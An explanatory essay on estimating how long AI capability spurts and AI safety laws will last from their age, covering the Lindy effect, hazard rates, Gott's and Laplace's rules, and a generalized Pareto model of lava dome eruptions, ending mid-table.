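# Forecasting how long AI capability spurts and safety regimes will last from how long they have lasted so far

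## What does it mean to forecast an ending from time elapsed?

A forecast from elapsed time estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. People have made such forecasts about books in print, Broadway plays, the reigns of political leaders and the lives of animals. For some of these, a longer past goes with a longer future. This is called the Lindy effect. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote by the writer Albert Goldman, in which people discussed comedians' careers at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. Other things tend to have less time left the older they are. A person of ninety, for example, has fewer years left on average than a person of thirty.

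In December 2026, two questions about artificial intelligence (AI) have this form: how long will the present fast pace of progress continue, and how long will a given safety rule stay in force?

Existing answers to the first question conflict. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, used figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to show that the length of task models can complete had gone from doubling every seven months to doubling about every three and a half. The post's best guess was that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI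 development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects progress to get faster still, because AI now helps to build AI. The post bases its forecast on computing budgets and Christiano bases his on automated research, so neither forecast uses how long the fast progress has lasted so far.

California's law against catastrophic accidents and crimes involving AI illustrates the second question. It was enacted at the end of September 2025, after lobbying by technology companies had weakened it, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. The California law has had opponents in Washington for most of the time since it was enacted. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive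 order* (2025) describes a presidential order against state AI laws that came less than three months after the law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override such laws for three years. Someone who knows all this may still wonder whether knowing how long the law has lasted so far would improve a forecast of how much longer it will last.

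### The vocabulary of durations

An *episode* is a stretch of time with a start and an end, such as the period from the California law's enactment to the day it stops having force. *Elapsed time*, written s, is how long the episode has lasted on the day of the forecast. On 5 December 2026, s for the law is a little over 14 months. *Remaining duration* is the time from the forecast to the episode's end. If Congress overrode the law on 5 December 2027, its remaining duration on 5 December 2026 would be twelve months.

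A forecaster has to decide when an episode starts and what counts as its end. Counting from when a law's duties begin to bind, instead of from enactment, gives a smaller s for the same law. The draft bill makes the end harder to define. If Congress overrides the law for three years and it then comes back into force, one forecaster will count an ending and another an interruption. There may be no right answer, but the forecaster has to use the same definitions for every episode in the comparison and settle them before looking at the results.

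The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that an episode lasts longer than t. If t is in months and S(24) is 0.4 for some kind of law, then four in ten such laws last more than two years.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an episode ends now, given that it has not ended yet. A law in force today with a hazard of 4% a month has about a 4% chance of ending within the next month. Formally, the hazard rate is f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of an ending at time t and S(t), the survival function, is the probability that the episode lasts beyond t. People often forget to divide by S(t). Very few people die at 105 because very few reach that age, but the hazard for those who do is very high. The hazard rates at all ages determine the survival function, and vice versa.

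The *median remaining duration* is the time within which an episode has an even chance of ending, given its age. If half of the laws that reach the age of two are gone by the age of five, the median remaining duration at two is three years. The probability that an episode lasts a further r months after having lasted s is S(s + r)/S(s), and the median remaining duration is the r that makes this one half. On a graph of the survival curve S, it is the horizontal distance from the present age to the point where the curve has dropped to half its height at that age.

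A *censored episode* is one still running when someone collects the data, so only its minimum duration is known. The astrophysicist Richard Gott listed the 44 Broadway plays running on the day a paper of his appeared in 1993. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016. The other two were still running, so anyone compiling durations that year could record only a minimum for them. The California law is censored, and so is the present fast pace of AI progress. A more recent commitment by the AI company Anthropic is censored too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a delay of "at least six weeks, from November to January" in training the next model. Leaving such cases out until they finish would bias the data towards short durations, because the episodes that last longest are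 the most likely to be still running.

### Three answers, with numbers

As a spurt or regime ages, its expected remaining time can stay the same, shrink, or grow. Each case has a different survival function, and a hypothetical kind of rule shows how much these functions differ.

Suppose first that the hazard is constant and that rules of this kind last 24 months on average. The hazard is then 1/24, or about 4.2% a month, and S(t) = e^(−t/24). A rule that has lasted s months will last another r months with probability e^(−(s + r)/24) / e^(−s/24) = e^(−r/24), which does not depend on s. The median remaining duration is 24 × ln 2, or 16.6 months, whether the rule was enacted yesterday or ten years ago. Statisticians call such a duration memoryless. The usual physical example is a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next year does not depend on how long it has existed.

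If the durations are instead spread evenly between 0 and 48 months, the average is still 24 months, but no rule lasts longer than 48. The survival function is the straight line S(t) = 1 − t/48. The median remaining duration at age s is half the time left before the limit, (48 − s)/2, which is 24 months at the start and 12 months at age 24. The hazard doubles over the same period, from about 2.1% a month to 4.2%, and doubles again by age 36. Anything that uses up a finite supply might behave a little like this. For example, *METR Time Horizons* argues that the growth in spending on chips cannot continue much past 2030, because the next steps would cost trillions of dollars.

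The remaining possibility is a heavy tail, where very long durations are much more likely than under a constant hazard. An example is S(t) = 1/(1 + t/24). Half of the rules end within 24 months, as with the even spread, but a third last more than four years and one in six lasts more than ten. Under the constant hazard, fewer than one in a hundred lasts ten years. The hazard at age s is 1/(24 + s), so it starts at 4.2% a month, as in the constant case, and halves by 24 months. The chance of lasting a further r months is (24 + s)/(24 + s + r), which equals one half when r = 24 + s. The median remaining duration is therefore 24 months for a new rule and 48 months for a rule that is 24 months old.

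| Elapsed time (months) | Median remaining, constant hazard | Median remaining, even spread over 0–48 | Median remaining, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 18 | 36 |
| 24 | 16.6 | 12 | 48 |
| 36 | 16.6 | 6 | 60 |

The choice of model hardly matters for a brand-new rule, but for a three-year-old rule the heavy-tailed model's forecast is ten times as long as the even-spread model's. Whether age counts therefore matters mostly for old episodes, which are also the rarest in any data set.

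At the California law's age of 14 months, the three medians would be 16.6, 17 and 38 months. These are not forecasts for the law, because the 24 and the 48 were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimated from real laws. The first two medians are practically the same, even though one assumes a constant hazard and the other a rising one, which imply opposite things about ageing. A correct forecast of "about a year and a half" would therefore not show which assumption was true.

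The heavy-tailed example is a Lindy effect in what Ord calls the broad sense, in which the expected future grows with age. In the narrower versions, either the mean or the median remaining duration always equals the age. The two versions cannot both hold, because the mean version requires the tail of the survival function to fall off as 1/t², while the median version requires a much heavier tail that falls off as 1/t. In the example, the median remaining duration is the age plus 24 months, so it comes close to the median version only for episodes much older than two years.

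### Why the median and not the average

With a tail this heavy, the average duration is infinite, because the average is the area under the survival curve, and the area under 1/(1 + t/24) grows without limit. If we count any rule that lasts more than ten years as lasting exactly ten, the average is 43 months. With a cap of a hundred years it is 94 months, and with a cap of a thousand years it is 149 months. The median is 24 months in every case.

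Every rule ends eventually, even if the average duration is infinite, because the average only summarizes the distribution. Ord's practical objection to using the average seems right. When the tail exponent is 1 or less, the average depends on durations far longer than any on record, and something the model leaves out may well cut those durations short. An average that is infinite from the start also cannot rise with age, so it cannot be used to state the Lindy effect. The median avoids both problems. It also gives the smallest average error when overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally.

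The median leaves a lot out. At the start, the even spread and the heavy tail both have a median of 24 months, but the middle half of the durations runs from 12 to 36 months for the even spread and from 8 to 72 months for the heavy tail. A median from a heavy-tailed model therefore needs a range beside it. The far end of that range has some of the same trouble as the average. On the heavy-tailed curve, one rule in twenty lasts more than 38 years, and no AI safety law is nearly old enough for anyone to check that.

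### A claim about the hazard rate

The saying "the longer it has lasted, the longer it will last" is a claim that the hazard rate falls with age. The median remaining duration grows if the hazard falls steadily, stays the same if it is constant, and shrinks if it rises steadily.

That makes the claim testable, at least where there are enough episodes. A researcher can take rules of one kind and count, among those that reached the age of one year, the share that ended in the following six months, then do the same for those that reached two years and three. Censored episodes belong in the count for each period that someone observed in full. If the shares fall with age, the proverb holds for rules of that kind, and if they stay level or rise, it does not. The groups get smaller with age, because each contains only the survivors of the one before. Twenty rules at the start may leave four at the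 age of three, and whether one or two of those four then end is very weak evidence about the rate.

A forecaster's estimate of how much longer something will last can rise as it ages, even if the thing itself does not change, and no amount of data about a single episode removes this complication. Ord's example is a radioactive isotope whose half-life the observer does not know. Each hour without a decay is evidence that the isotope is long-lived, so the estimate of the time remaining goes up, although the atom has not changed. Ord therefore distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the recorded durations of many things and which data can refute, from an epistemic one, which lies in the estimates that a rational observer makes from limited knowledge. No experiment can refute the epistemic kind. One can only ask whether the observer's starting assumptions were reasonable and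 whether better information was available.

A safety rule that has stood for five years may have become harder to repeal, because companies have built their procedures around it and officials have made careers of enforcing it. Or it may be that nobody with power much minded the rule in the first place. The forecast of its remaining life could be the same in both cases, so a rising estimate is not enough to show that the rule has become harder to repeal. This matters to a legislator who passes a weak rule in the hope that it will become harder to repeal if it survives its first few years.

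## Why might something that has lasted longer be expected to last longer still?

Suppose a legislature passes 200 safety rules on the same day. Half are fragile, with a hazard of 10% a month, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 1%. The hazards never change, and nobody can tell which rules are which. After two years, about 9 fragile rules and 79 sturdy ones remain. The average hazard among the rules still in force has fallen from 5.5% a month to 1.9%, and the median remaining duration has risen from 18 months to 58.

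This is a Lindy effect, and it arises because most of the fragile rules have already been repealed, not because any rule has become harder to repeal. The same numbers apply to a single rule if a forecaster initially thinks it is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. Once the rule has lasted two years, the chance that it is fragile has fallen to about 10%, which lengthens the forecast of its remaining life.

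### From an unknown hazard to a heavy tail

Real hazards take more than two values. The Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a shape a and a rate b, is a convenient way to describe their spread. Under it, a hazard of k has a weight proportional to k^(a−1) e^(−bk), and the average hazard is a/b. For a given average, a larger a means the hazards lie closer together. If k is a chance per month, b is a number of months.

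An episode with hazard k lasts beyond t with probability e^(−kt). A forecaster who does not know k has to average this over all possible values, weighting each by its Gamma density:

S(t) = ∫ e^(−kt) × [b^a / Γ(a)] k^(a−1) e^(−bk) dk, for k from 0 to infinity.

Here b^a / Γ(a) is just the constant that makes the weights add up to one. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b + t)k), so what remains under the integral is another Gamma density without its constant, this time with rate b + t. That integral equals Γ(a)/(b + t)^a. The Γ(a) cancels, which leaves

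S(t) = b^a / (b + t)^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

This is a *generalized Pareto distribution* with a heavy tail. It is usually written as (1 + t/β)^(−α), where α is the tail exponent and β the scale, so here the shape a of the hazards is the tail exponent of the durations. The earlier heavy-tailed example, 1/(1 + t/24), has a = 1 and b = 24. A forecaster who believes that the hazard averages 1/24 a month but is very unsure of it gets that curve, and would get the constant-hazard curve if certain that the hazard was 1/24.

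An episode with hazard k survives to age s with probability e^(−ks), so observing that it has survived multiplies the weight on each k by that factor. The weights become k^(a−1) e^(−(b + s)k), which is a Gamma distribution with the same shape and with rate b + s. Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post also called *The Lindy Effect*, calls this the "just add the age" trick. The average hazard falls from a/b to a/(b + s), and the median remaining duration is (b + s)(2^(1/a) − 1), which grows linearly with age. With a = 1 and b = 24, the forecaster starts with a 9% chance that the hazard exceeds 10% a month, and after two years that chance falls to 0.8%. In Dorsch's more extreme example, something with a hazard of 0.01% a year has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, while a hazard of 30% a year makes that practically impossible.

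How much the age matters depends heavily on a. The four forecasters below all start with an average hazard of 1/24 a month.

| Belief about the hazard | Median remaining when new (months) | At 2 years | At 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 1/24 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| a = 4, b = 96 | 18.2 | 22.7 | 40.9 |
| a = 1, b = 24 | 24 | 48 | 144 |
| a = 1/2, b = 12 | 36 | 108 | 396 |

Most very old episodes had a hazard close to zero all along, so the tail depends on how many such episodes there are. As the hazard k approaches zero, its density falls to zero if a = 4 but rises sharply if a = 1/2. Choosing a tail exponent therefore means assuming how common nearly permanent episodes are, and a few years of records provide very little evidence about that.

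The argument also works in reverse, from the Lindy effect to the distribution. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, which uses the durations of strikes as its example, proves that the Gamma mixture is the only distribution whose median remaining duration rises linearly with age. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, ties the stricter claim that the median is proportional to age to the Pareto distribution, a pure power law. In Ord's summary of that result, if the median remaining duration is always q times the age, the tail exponent must be ln 2 / ln(1 + q), which is 1 for q = 1 and 1/2 for q = 3. (Strictly, a survival curve with small ripples that repeat each time age grows by a fixed factor would also fit, but nobody has a reason to expect those.) Someone who predicts "about as long again" at every age is therefore assuming a particular and rather extreme distribution, perhaps without noticing.

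### Laplace's urn

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace averaged over an unknown chance, using the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each one back, and the first n are all white. If every proportion of black balls was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which he used to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. The chance that at least m more white balls follow is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is one half when m = n + 1. A run of white balls is thus about as likely as not to double in length, even though the mixture in the urn stays the same.

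Ord extends this to continuous time by assuming that the hazard is equally likely to take any value between 0 and some maximum K. The averaged survival function is then (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). As t grows, the exponential soon becomes negligible, leaving 1/(Kt), a tail with exponent 1. A Gamma distribution of hazards with a = 1 gives a tail with the same exponent, because in both cases the density at a hazard of zero is positive and finite.

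Laplace's rule requires a choice of what to count as a draw. An AI safety rule that has survived 14 months has a 44% chance of ending in the following year if each month is a draw, 46% if each day is, and 33% if only whole years count, since it has then survived one draw. The choice matters little once the count is large, but AI safety rules are young enough for it to matter. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* proposes a standard for making this choice. It also finds Gott's arguments flawed but one of his conclusions plausible, because that conclusion is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule.

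### Gott at the Berlin Wall

In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's time has passed, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters has passed, so its future is a third as long as its past. Gott therefore told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

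Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least another Y times its present age, so the median remaining duration equals its present age. Gott calls the premise the Copernican principle, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. He has applied the rule to Stonehenge, the journal *Nature* and the human species. It gives the human species a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

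Gott later gave the argument a Bayesian form. Someone who knows nothing about a total duration T might consider every order of magnitude equally likely, which means a prior density proportional to 1/T. A visitor who arrives at a random moment is less likely to find something at exactly age s if its total duration is long, so Gott multiplies the prior by another 1/T. The result is proportional to 1/T² for all T greater than s, which is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

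The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), argues that the derivation is wrong. A small example shows the flaw he found. Suppose builders put up equal numbers of walls that last 10 years and walls that last 40. A traveller who arrives at a random date is four times as likely to find any given 40-year wall standing as any given 10-year wall, so the odds are four to one that a wall the traveller sees is a 40-year one. The traveller then learns that the wall is eight years old. A 10-year wall spends a tenth of its life at that age and a 40-year wall only a fortieth, so learning the age shifts the odds by a factor of four the other way, back to even. Gott's Bayesian version includes the second shift but leaves out the first.

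With both shifts included, the age only rules out total durations shorter than itself. The traveller's forecast is S(s + r)/S(s), the same as it would be without the Copernican argument. As Caves puts it, a person who learns the age is "at a special time", the time s after the beginning. Gott knew in 1969 that the Wall dated from 1961, so his visit came at a known point in its life and the argument from a random visit no longer applied. The argument would have applied if he had not known the Wall's age, but then he could not have used it to forecast a number of years.

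Gott's rule does follow from a correct calculation if the density of total durations T, before anyone knows the age, is proportional to 1/T². The hazard rate at each age is then one divided by the age. Caves accepts this starting point for something with no identifiable time scale, but argues that most things have one. Gott's rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150, which is far too high. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves suggests that institutions change with the people who run them, over something like a human lifetime. A constant hazard of one in 60 a year reduces the chance to 13%. If the hazard falls with age but the 60-year scale still has some influence, the chance is about 30%. Caves claims only that any reasonable attempt to include a time scale changes the answer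 a lot, not that either figure is correct.

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend Gott's main idea in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. Monton and Roush had called Gott's argument self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought Gott's argument mostly right. Monton and Kierland imagine a tourist who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two of them. According to the signs, one has been shooting for ten minutes and the other for years. The tourist would be astonished if the old one stopped within a few minutes but not at all surprised if the new one did. The philosopher Elliott Sober would rather make no forecast until someone has gathered data on geysers. Monton and Kierland reply that gathering data is a fine idea, but the tourist has to believe something in the meantime.

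Monton and Kierland reply to Caves that Gott's starting density could describe the things that exist now, instead of all the things that ever exist. That density would already account for long-lived things being easier to find, so there is no need to multiply by it again. The reply is fair, but it moves the disagreement to the choice of a starting density, where Monton and Kierland mostly agree with Caves. They write that the starting density decides whether age lengthens a forecast, shortens it or leaves it unchanged, and that people nearly always know enough to choose a better one than Gott's. Gott's argument survives only as a default for near-total ignorance, and the story of the random visit adds nothing to that default.

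That argument also fails whenever people are looking at something because of its age. Gott warns wedding guests against predicting, one minute after the vows, that the marriage will be over within 39 minutes. Forecasters also seldom come across a safety rule at a random moment, since they tend to look at it when it has just passed or when someone is trying to repeal it.

### Balanced and still far off

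Gott's rule is often wrong, but Ord shows that over whole lives its guesses are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose a man who will live to 80 guesses on every birthday that he will live as long again as he has so far. His guesses are too low until he is 40 and too high after that. The same change happens halfway through a life of any length, so the two kinds of error are equally common whatever the distribution of durations. Ord therefore calls the guess well calibrated, but he points out that it can still be very inaccurate.

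If everyone lived to exactly 80, the "same again" guess would be off by 40 years on average, while anyone who knew the lifespan could forecast without error. The guess's overestimates and underestimates also balance only across all ages together. In this example, the guess is always too low at age 10 and always too high at 70. A forecaster has one episode of one known age, so opposite errors at other ages do not make that forecast more accurate.

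In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department. He offered Gott a bet of $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance, so he should have expected to win $3,000 in total. Gott declined, saying that he does not bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six had died. Gott was right about when his rule applies, but that restriction means the rule may be useless for a dog known to be old. His published tests on plays and world leaders likewise pooled cases of all ages.

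### Drift, and real strengthening

In the urn and in the mixture of rules, the hazard is fixed and only the observer's information changes. A heavy tail can also arise when the thing itself changes at random. Ord describes a mechanism, suggested by the essayist Nassim Taleb, in which everything starts with the same level of health. That level then moves up and down at random with no trend, and the thing ends when its health falls to a lower limit. For a safety rule, the level might be its political support, and the limit the point at which a majority votes to repeal it.

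*Energy-constrained Brownian motion* (2026) uses the fact that when support follows Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, the time it takes to fall from its starting level to the limit has a Lévy distribution. In the long run, the survival function falls as one over the square root of time, a tail exponent of 1/2. The age therefore has to quadruple for the share of survivors to halve, so the median remaining duration is three times the age. This doesn't hold early on if a rule's support starts well above the limit, because support needs time to fall that far. The hazard for such a rule is close to zero at first and rises before it falls.

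Even a slight steady downward trend in support eventually removes the heavy tail, because rules that rise far above the limit by luck no longer stay there. Age also doesn't help a forecaster who can measure support directly. *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality* (2026), an actuarial paper, shows this for human vitality. If vitality v falls by an average of δ a year, the expected remaining life is v/δ at any age, even with random fluctuations. Similarly, if a rule's support is 20 points above the limit and falls by an average of 2 points a month, its expected remaining life is ten months, regardless of its age.

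The remaining mechanism is that things get stronger the longer they last. For example, companies and officials build their work around a rule, and the hazard of that individual rule then really falls with age. Taleb's version is antifragility, in which stresses themselves make a thing more robust. This mechanism does not imply any particular exponent, because how fast the hazard falls is an empirical question.

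### Where the effect stops

Ord gives two limits on how much unknown hazards can lengthen a forecast, and the 200 rules illustrate one of them. None of those rules has a hazard below 1% a month, so the median remaining duration can never exceed 69 months, the median for a constant hazard of 1%. After four years it is already 68 months. It barely grows after that because almost all the surviving rules are already the sturdy ones. Similarly, if every episode of a given kind always faces at least a small fixed chance of ending, say from elections or wars, a heavy tail describes its duration only approximately, and only for the first part of its life.

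The other limit concerns ageing, but the effect can persist even when each rule becomes steadily easier to repeal. Suppose every rule's hazard grows in proportion to its age, as k × t, where k is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and K. The averaged survival function still approaches a power law, 2/(Kt²), and the median remaining duration of an old rule is about 0.41 times its age, so it grows as the rule ages. This happens because each further year of survival is evidence that k is low, which lowers the expected hazard by more than the extra year of ageing raises it. The same holds if the hazard grows as any fixed power of age.

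A hazard that grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year, grows too fast for the Lindy effect to last, because the averaged hazard eventually settles at a constant level. Ord thinks this may be why human lifespans do not show the effect, since the hazard of death rises exponentially in later life.

### What age tells someone who already knows the hazard

If all rules of some kind share one constant but unknown hazard, the Lindy effect is purely epistemic. It arises only because a rule's survival is evidence that the hazard is low, so it disappears once forecasters know the hazard. Records of many other such rules nearly eliminate the effect too, because forecasters can use them to estimate the hazard. For the same reason, in Ord's example, one more person's survival hardly changes a forecast based on the lifespans of millions.

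If the rules have different hazards, as the 200 do, the effect is empirical. But someone who already knows that a particular rule has a hazard of 1% a month learns nothing more from its age about how long it will last. Ord's example is radioactive isotopes, which show the effect as a group although no single isotope does. A political insider who understands why one law is secure may also learn nothing from its age, unlike an outsider working from a table of past laws.

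If rules really do strengthen with age, the insider also needs to know a rule's age, or something else that shows how far it has strengthened. Durations alone, however many, cannot show whether the strengthening is real. If every rule had the same hazard, falling with age as a/(b + t), the survival function would be (1 + t/b)^(−a), the same as for the Gamma mixture.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a legislature protected some of its rules, chosen at random, from repeal for their first two years. If each rule has a fixed risk of repeal and the risks only differ between rules, surviving those two years is no evidence of sturdiness, because repeal was impossible. When the protection ended, the protected rules would at first be repealed at the same rate as new ones. In the example of the 200 rules, that is 5.5% a month, compared with 1.9% for rules that survived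 two years without protection. If two years of enforcement had built up support for the protected rules, they would be repealed more slowly than new ones. The result would be harder to interpret if Taleb is right that strength comes from surviving attacks, because the protection would have prevented the attacks.

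## How does a generalized Pareto model turn past episodes into a forecast?

The Gamma mixture gives the general form of the curve, but a forecast also requires estimating the tail exponent α and the scale β from past episodes. *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* (Wolpert, Ogburn and Calder, 2016) estimates them for volcanoes, and the steps would be the same for laws or periods of fast progress.

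A lava dome is a mound of lava too thick to flow far from its vent. Domes can explode or collapse into deadly flows of hot gas and rock, so people nearby need to know whether to wait out an eruption or resettle. The study's main forecasts are for Soufrière Hills, on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and Sinabung, in Indonesia. A US disaster assistance programme used the analysis to tell Indonesia's geological agency that Sinabung would most likely keep erupting for several more years. This helped officials plan evacuations.

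### Deciding what one eruption is

Dome eruptions stop and start, sometimes with years in between. Wolpert and colleagues count a period as a single eruption if the literature describes the volcano as continuously active, if pauses in dome growth last less than two years, or if signs of unrest continue throughout a pause. By this definition, Merapi, in Indonesia, had been erupting since August 1768. Under an older convention, an eruption ends after three months without activity, which would split many of the long eruptions into short ones. Sparks and Aspinall had fitted the same kind of model in 2004 to individual periods of dome growth, and Wolpert and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are not comparable.

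The definition also affects which eruptions count as still running. Soufrière Hills was quiet in early 2015, but the study counts it as running, at an age of 19.7 years. The forecast for it applies only if the quiet spell was a pause. Under a two-year rule, nobody can be sure an eruption has ended until two years after it stops.

The database holds 228 eruptions at 127 volcanoes, of which 177 have a recorded duration. On 15 March 2015, 163 of those had ended and 14 were still running. Of the ended eruptions, 145 lasted less than six years, but 14 lasted more than ten, including 9 that lasted more than twenty. One at Sangay, in Ecuador, lasted 188 years. All the running eruptions except Sinabung's had already lasted at least ten years. The 51 eruptions without a recorded duration had to be left out. If short eruptions are more likely to lack good records, which seems plausible for past centuries,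 long ones are overrepresented among the remaining 177.

### One likelihood for ended and running eruptions

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown parameters α and β. An eruption that ended after t years contributes the probability density at t, which is (α/β)(1 + t/β)^(−α−1). An eruption still running after t years contributes the probability of lasting longer than t, which is (1 + t/β)^(−α). The likelihood is the product of all 177 contributions, and the maximum likelihood estimates are the values of α and β that make it largest.

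For any fixed β, the best α has a simple formula:

α = n / Σ ln(1 + t/β),

where n is the number of ended eruptions and the sum covers all eruptions, ended and running. A computer therefore only has to search over β. The formula resembles the usual estimate of a constant hazard, which is the number of endings divided by the total time observed. Here each duration goes through a logarithm first, so a 200-year eruption counts for much less than a hundred times a two-year one.

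Wolpert and colleagues find α = 0.6487 and β = 0.7018 years. The sum of logarithms must then be 163/0.6487, or about 251. The 14 eruptions still running account for 51 of that, about a fifth, although they make up only 8% of the eruptions. With β unchanged, leaving them out would raise α to 0.81, and treating them as having ended on the day of the count would raise it to 0.70.

Re-estimating both parameters makes the difference larger. For volcanoes that erupt andesite, a rock with a medium silica content, the study reports α = 1.09 and β = 1.21 from the 94 ended eruptions alone, but α = 0.58 and β = 0.60 once the 11 ongoing ones are included. For Soufrière Hills, which belongs to this group, the median remaining duration is 47 years with all the data but would be 19 years without the ongoing eruptions. A forecaster who used only finished eruptions would therefore get a forecast less than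 half as long.

The heavy-tailed curve fits the record well. A standard goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value of 0.16, meaning that deviations at least this large would occur 16% of the time if the model were true. For a constant hazard the p-value is about 10^(−26), because that model makes the longest eruptions far too unlikely. A constant hazard estimated from these data implies an average duration of 8 to 12 years, and the chance of an eruption lasting as long as Merapi's would then be less than one in a hundred million.

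However, the study's standard errors are much too small. It reports 0.013 for α, but even if β were known exactly, the standard error from 163 endings would be at least α/√163, or 0.051. The usual large-sample formula when β is unknown is α(α + 1)/√n, which gives about 0.084. The 95% confidence interval for α is then roughly 0.48 to 0.81, which puts the median for Soufrière Hills between about 28 and 65 years.

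### Adding the age

As with the Gamma mixture, a forecaster only has to add the age s to the scale. β becomes β + s, α stays the same, and the median remaining duration is

(β + s)(2^(1/α) − 1).

With α = 0.6487, the factor in the second bracket is 1.91, so each additional year of age adds 1.91 years to the median. For Soufrière Hills, the median is (0.70 + 19.7) × 1.91, or about 39 years.

| Eruption | Age in March 2015 (years) | Chance of ending within a year | Median remaining (years) |
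|---|---|---|---|
| A new one | 0 | 44% | 1.3 |
| Sinabung | 1.49 | 22% | 4.2 |
| Soufrière Hills | 19.7 | 3.1% | 39 |
| Merapi | 246.6 | 0.26% | about 470 |

β sets the scale of the forecast for a new eruption, but it hardly matters for Soufrière Hills and Merapi, because its value of 0.7 years is small compared with the ages of those eruptions. Their forecasts depend almost entirely on α and on the start date the database gives for each eruption.

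Other points of the forecast follow from (β + s)[(1 − q)^(−1/α) − 1], which gives the time by which the eruption will have ended with probability q. Wolpert and colleagues mislabel it as the time that the eruption will outlast with probability q. For Soufrière Hills, q = 0.25 gives 11.4 years, and the chance of the eruption lasting longer than that is 75%. The two readings agree only at the median. The study's own table of quartiles uses the formula correctly, but anyone who relies on the label will swap the probabilities of the eruption ending and continuing. Their peer-reviewed manuscript, published through the University of Edinburgh, has the same label.

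The study's summary gives ranges of 10–139 years for Soufrière Hills and 1–17 years for Sinabung. Each range covers only the middle half of the forecast, so there is an even chance that the eruption's remaining duration will fall outside it, whereas scientists usually quote wider intervals. The α and β above give a 90% range for Soufrière Hills of 1.7 to about 2,000 years. That range follows from the model but is nearly useless to the people of Montserrat, though they could plan around the roughly three-in-four chance that the eruption lasts at least another ten years.

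### Adding what else is known

Magma rich in silica is stickier, and the study asks whether silica content helps to predict how long an eruption lasts. One version fits a separate curve to each of three rock types. Another lets both parameters vary smoothly with the silica percentage X:

α = 0.6923 × e^(0.0447(X − 60)), β = 0.7915 × e^(0.1302(X − 60)).

Each extra percentage point of silica raises α by about 5% and β by about 14%. A larger β makes endings in the first years less likely, but a larger α thins the tail, so the net effect depends on how long the eruption has already lasted. This version can use all 177 eruptions to forecast any one of them, which helps with rock types that have few cases.

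| Silica | Median for a new eruption (years) | Median remaining after 20 years (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 77 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 36 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 21 |

New eruptions of silica-rich magma tend to last longer than other new eruptions, but among eruptions that have already lasted twenty years, the silica-rich ones tend to have the least time left. Asking only whether silica makes eruptions longer would have missed this. The thin tail may arise because many silica-rich domes form from what remains in the chamber after a large explosion, which leaves little magma to sustain them.

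The evidence for an effect of silica is moderate. Wolpert and colleagues compare the versions with two scores that reward fit and penalize extra parameters. The versions that use rock type or silica do better on the Akaike criterion, but the single curve for all eruptions does better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily. Judging by the Akaike scores, an improvement in fit as large as the smooth version's would occur about 1.4% of the time if silica made no difference. The rock-type version is also fragile, because the heavy tail for silica-rich domes depends on a single ongoing eruption, while the durations of the 29 that have ended look exponential.

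A short record limits this step more than any other. The single curve has two parameters, the smooth version has four and the rock-type version has six. A database of 177 eruptions is just about large enough to choose between them, but one of ten laws would not be.

### Averaging over the parameters

The forecasts so far are *plug-in* forecasts, which treat the best estimates of α and β as if they were the true values. A Bayesian forecast instead multiplies a prior distribution for the parameters by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each combination of values is given the data. Averaging the survival curve over the posterior then gives the *predictive distribution*.

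Wolpert and colleagues do the averaging by simulation. A computer takes a million steps through the possible parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and saves every thousandth step. Each of the thousand saved combinations of parameter values gives a survival curve for the volcano, and the forecast is the average of these curves. With the smooth silica model, the results are close to the plug-in ones.

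| Remaining duration (years) | 25% ended by | 50% ended by | 75% ended by |
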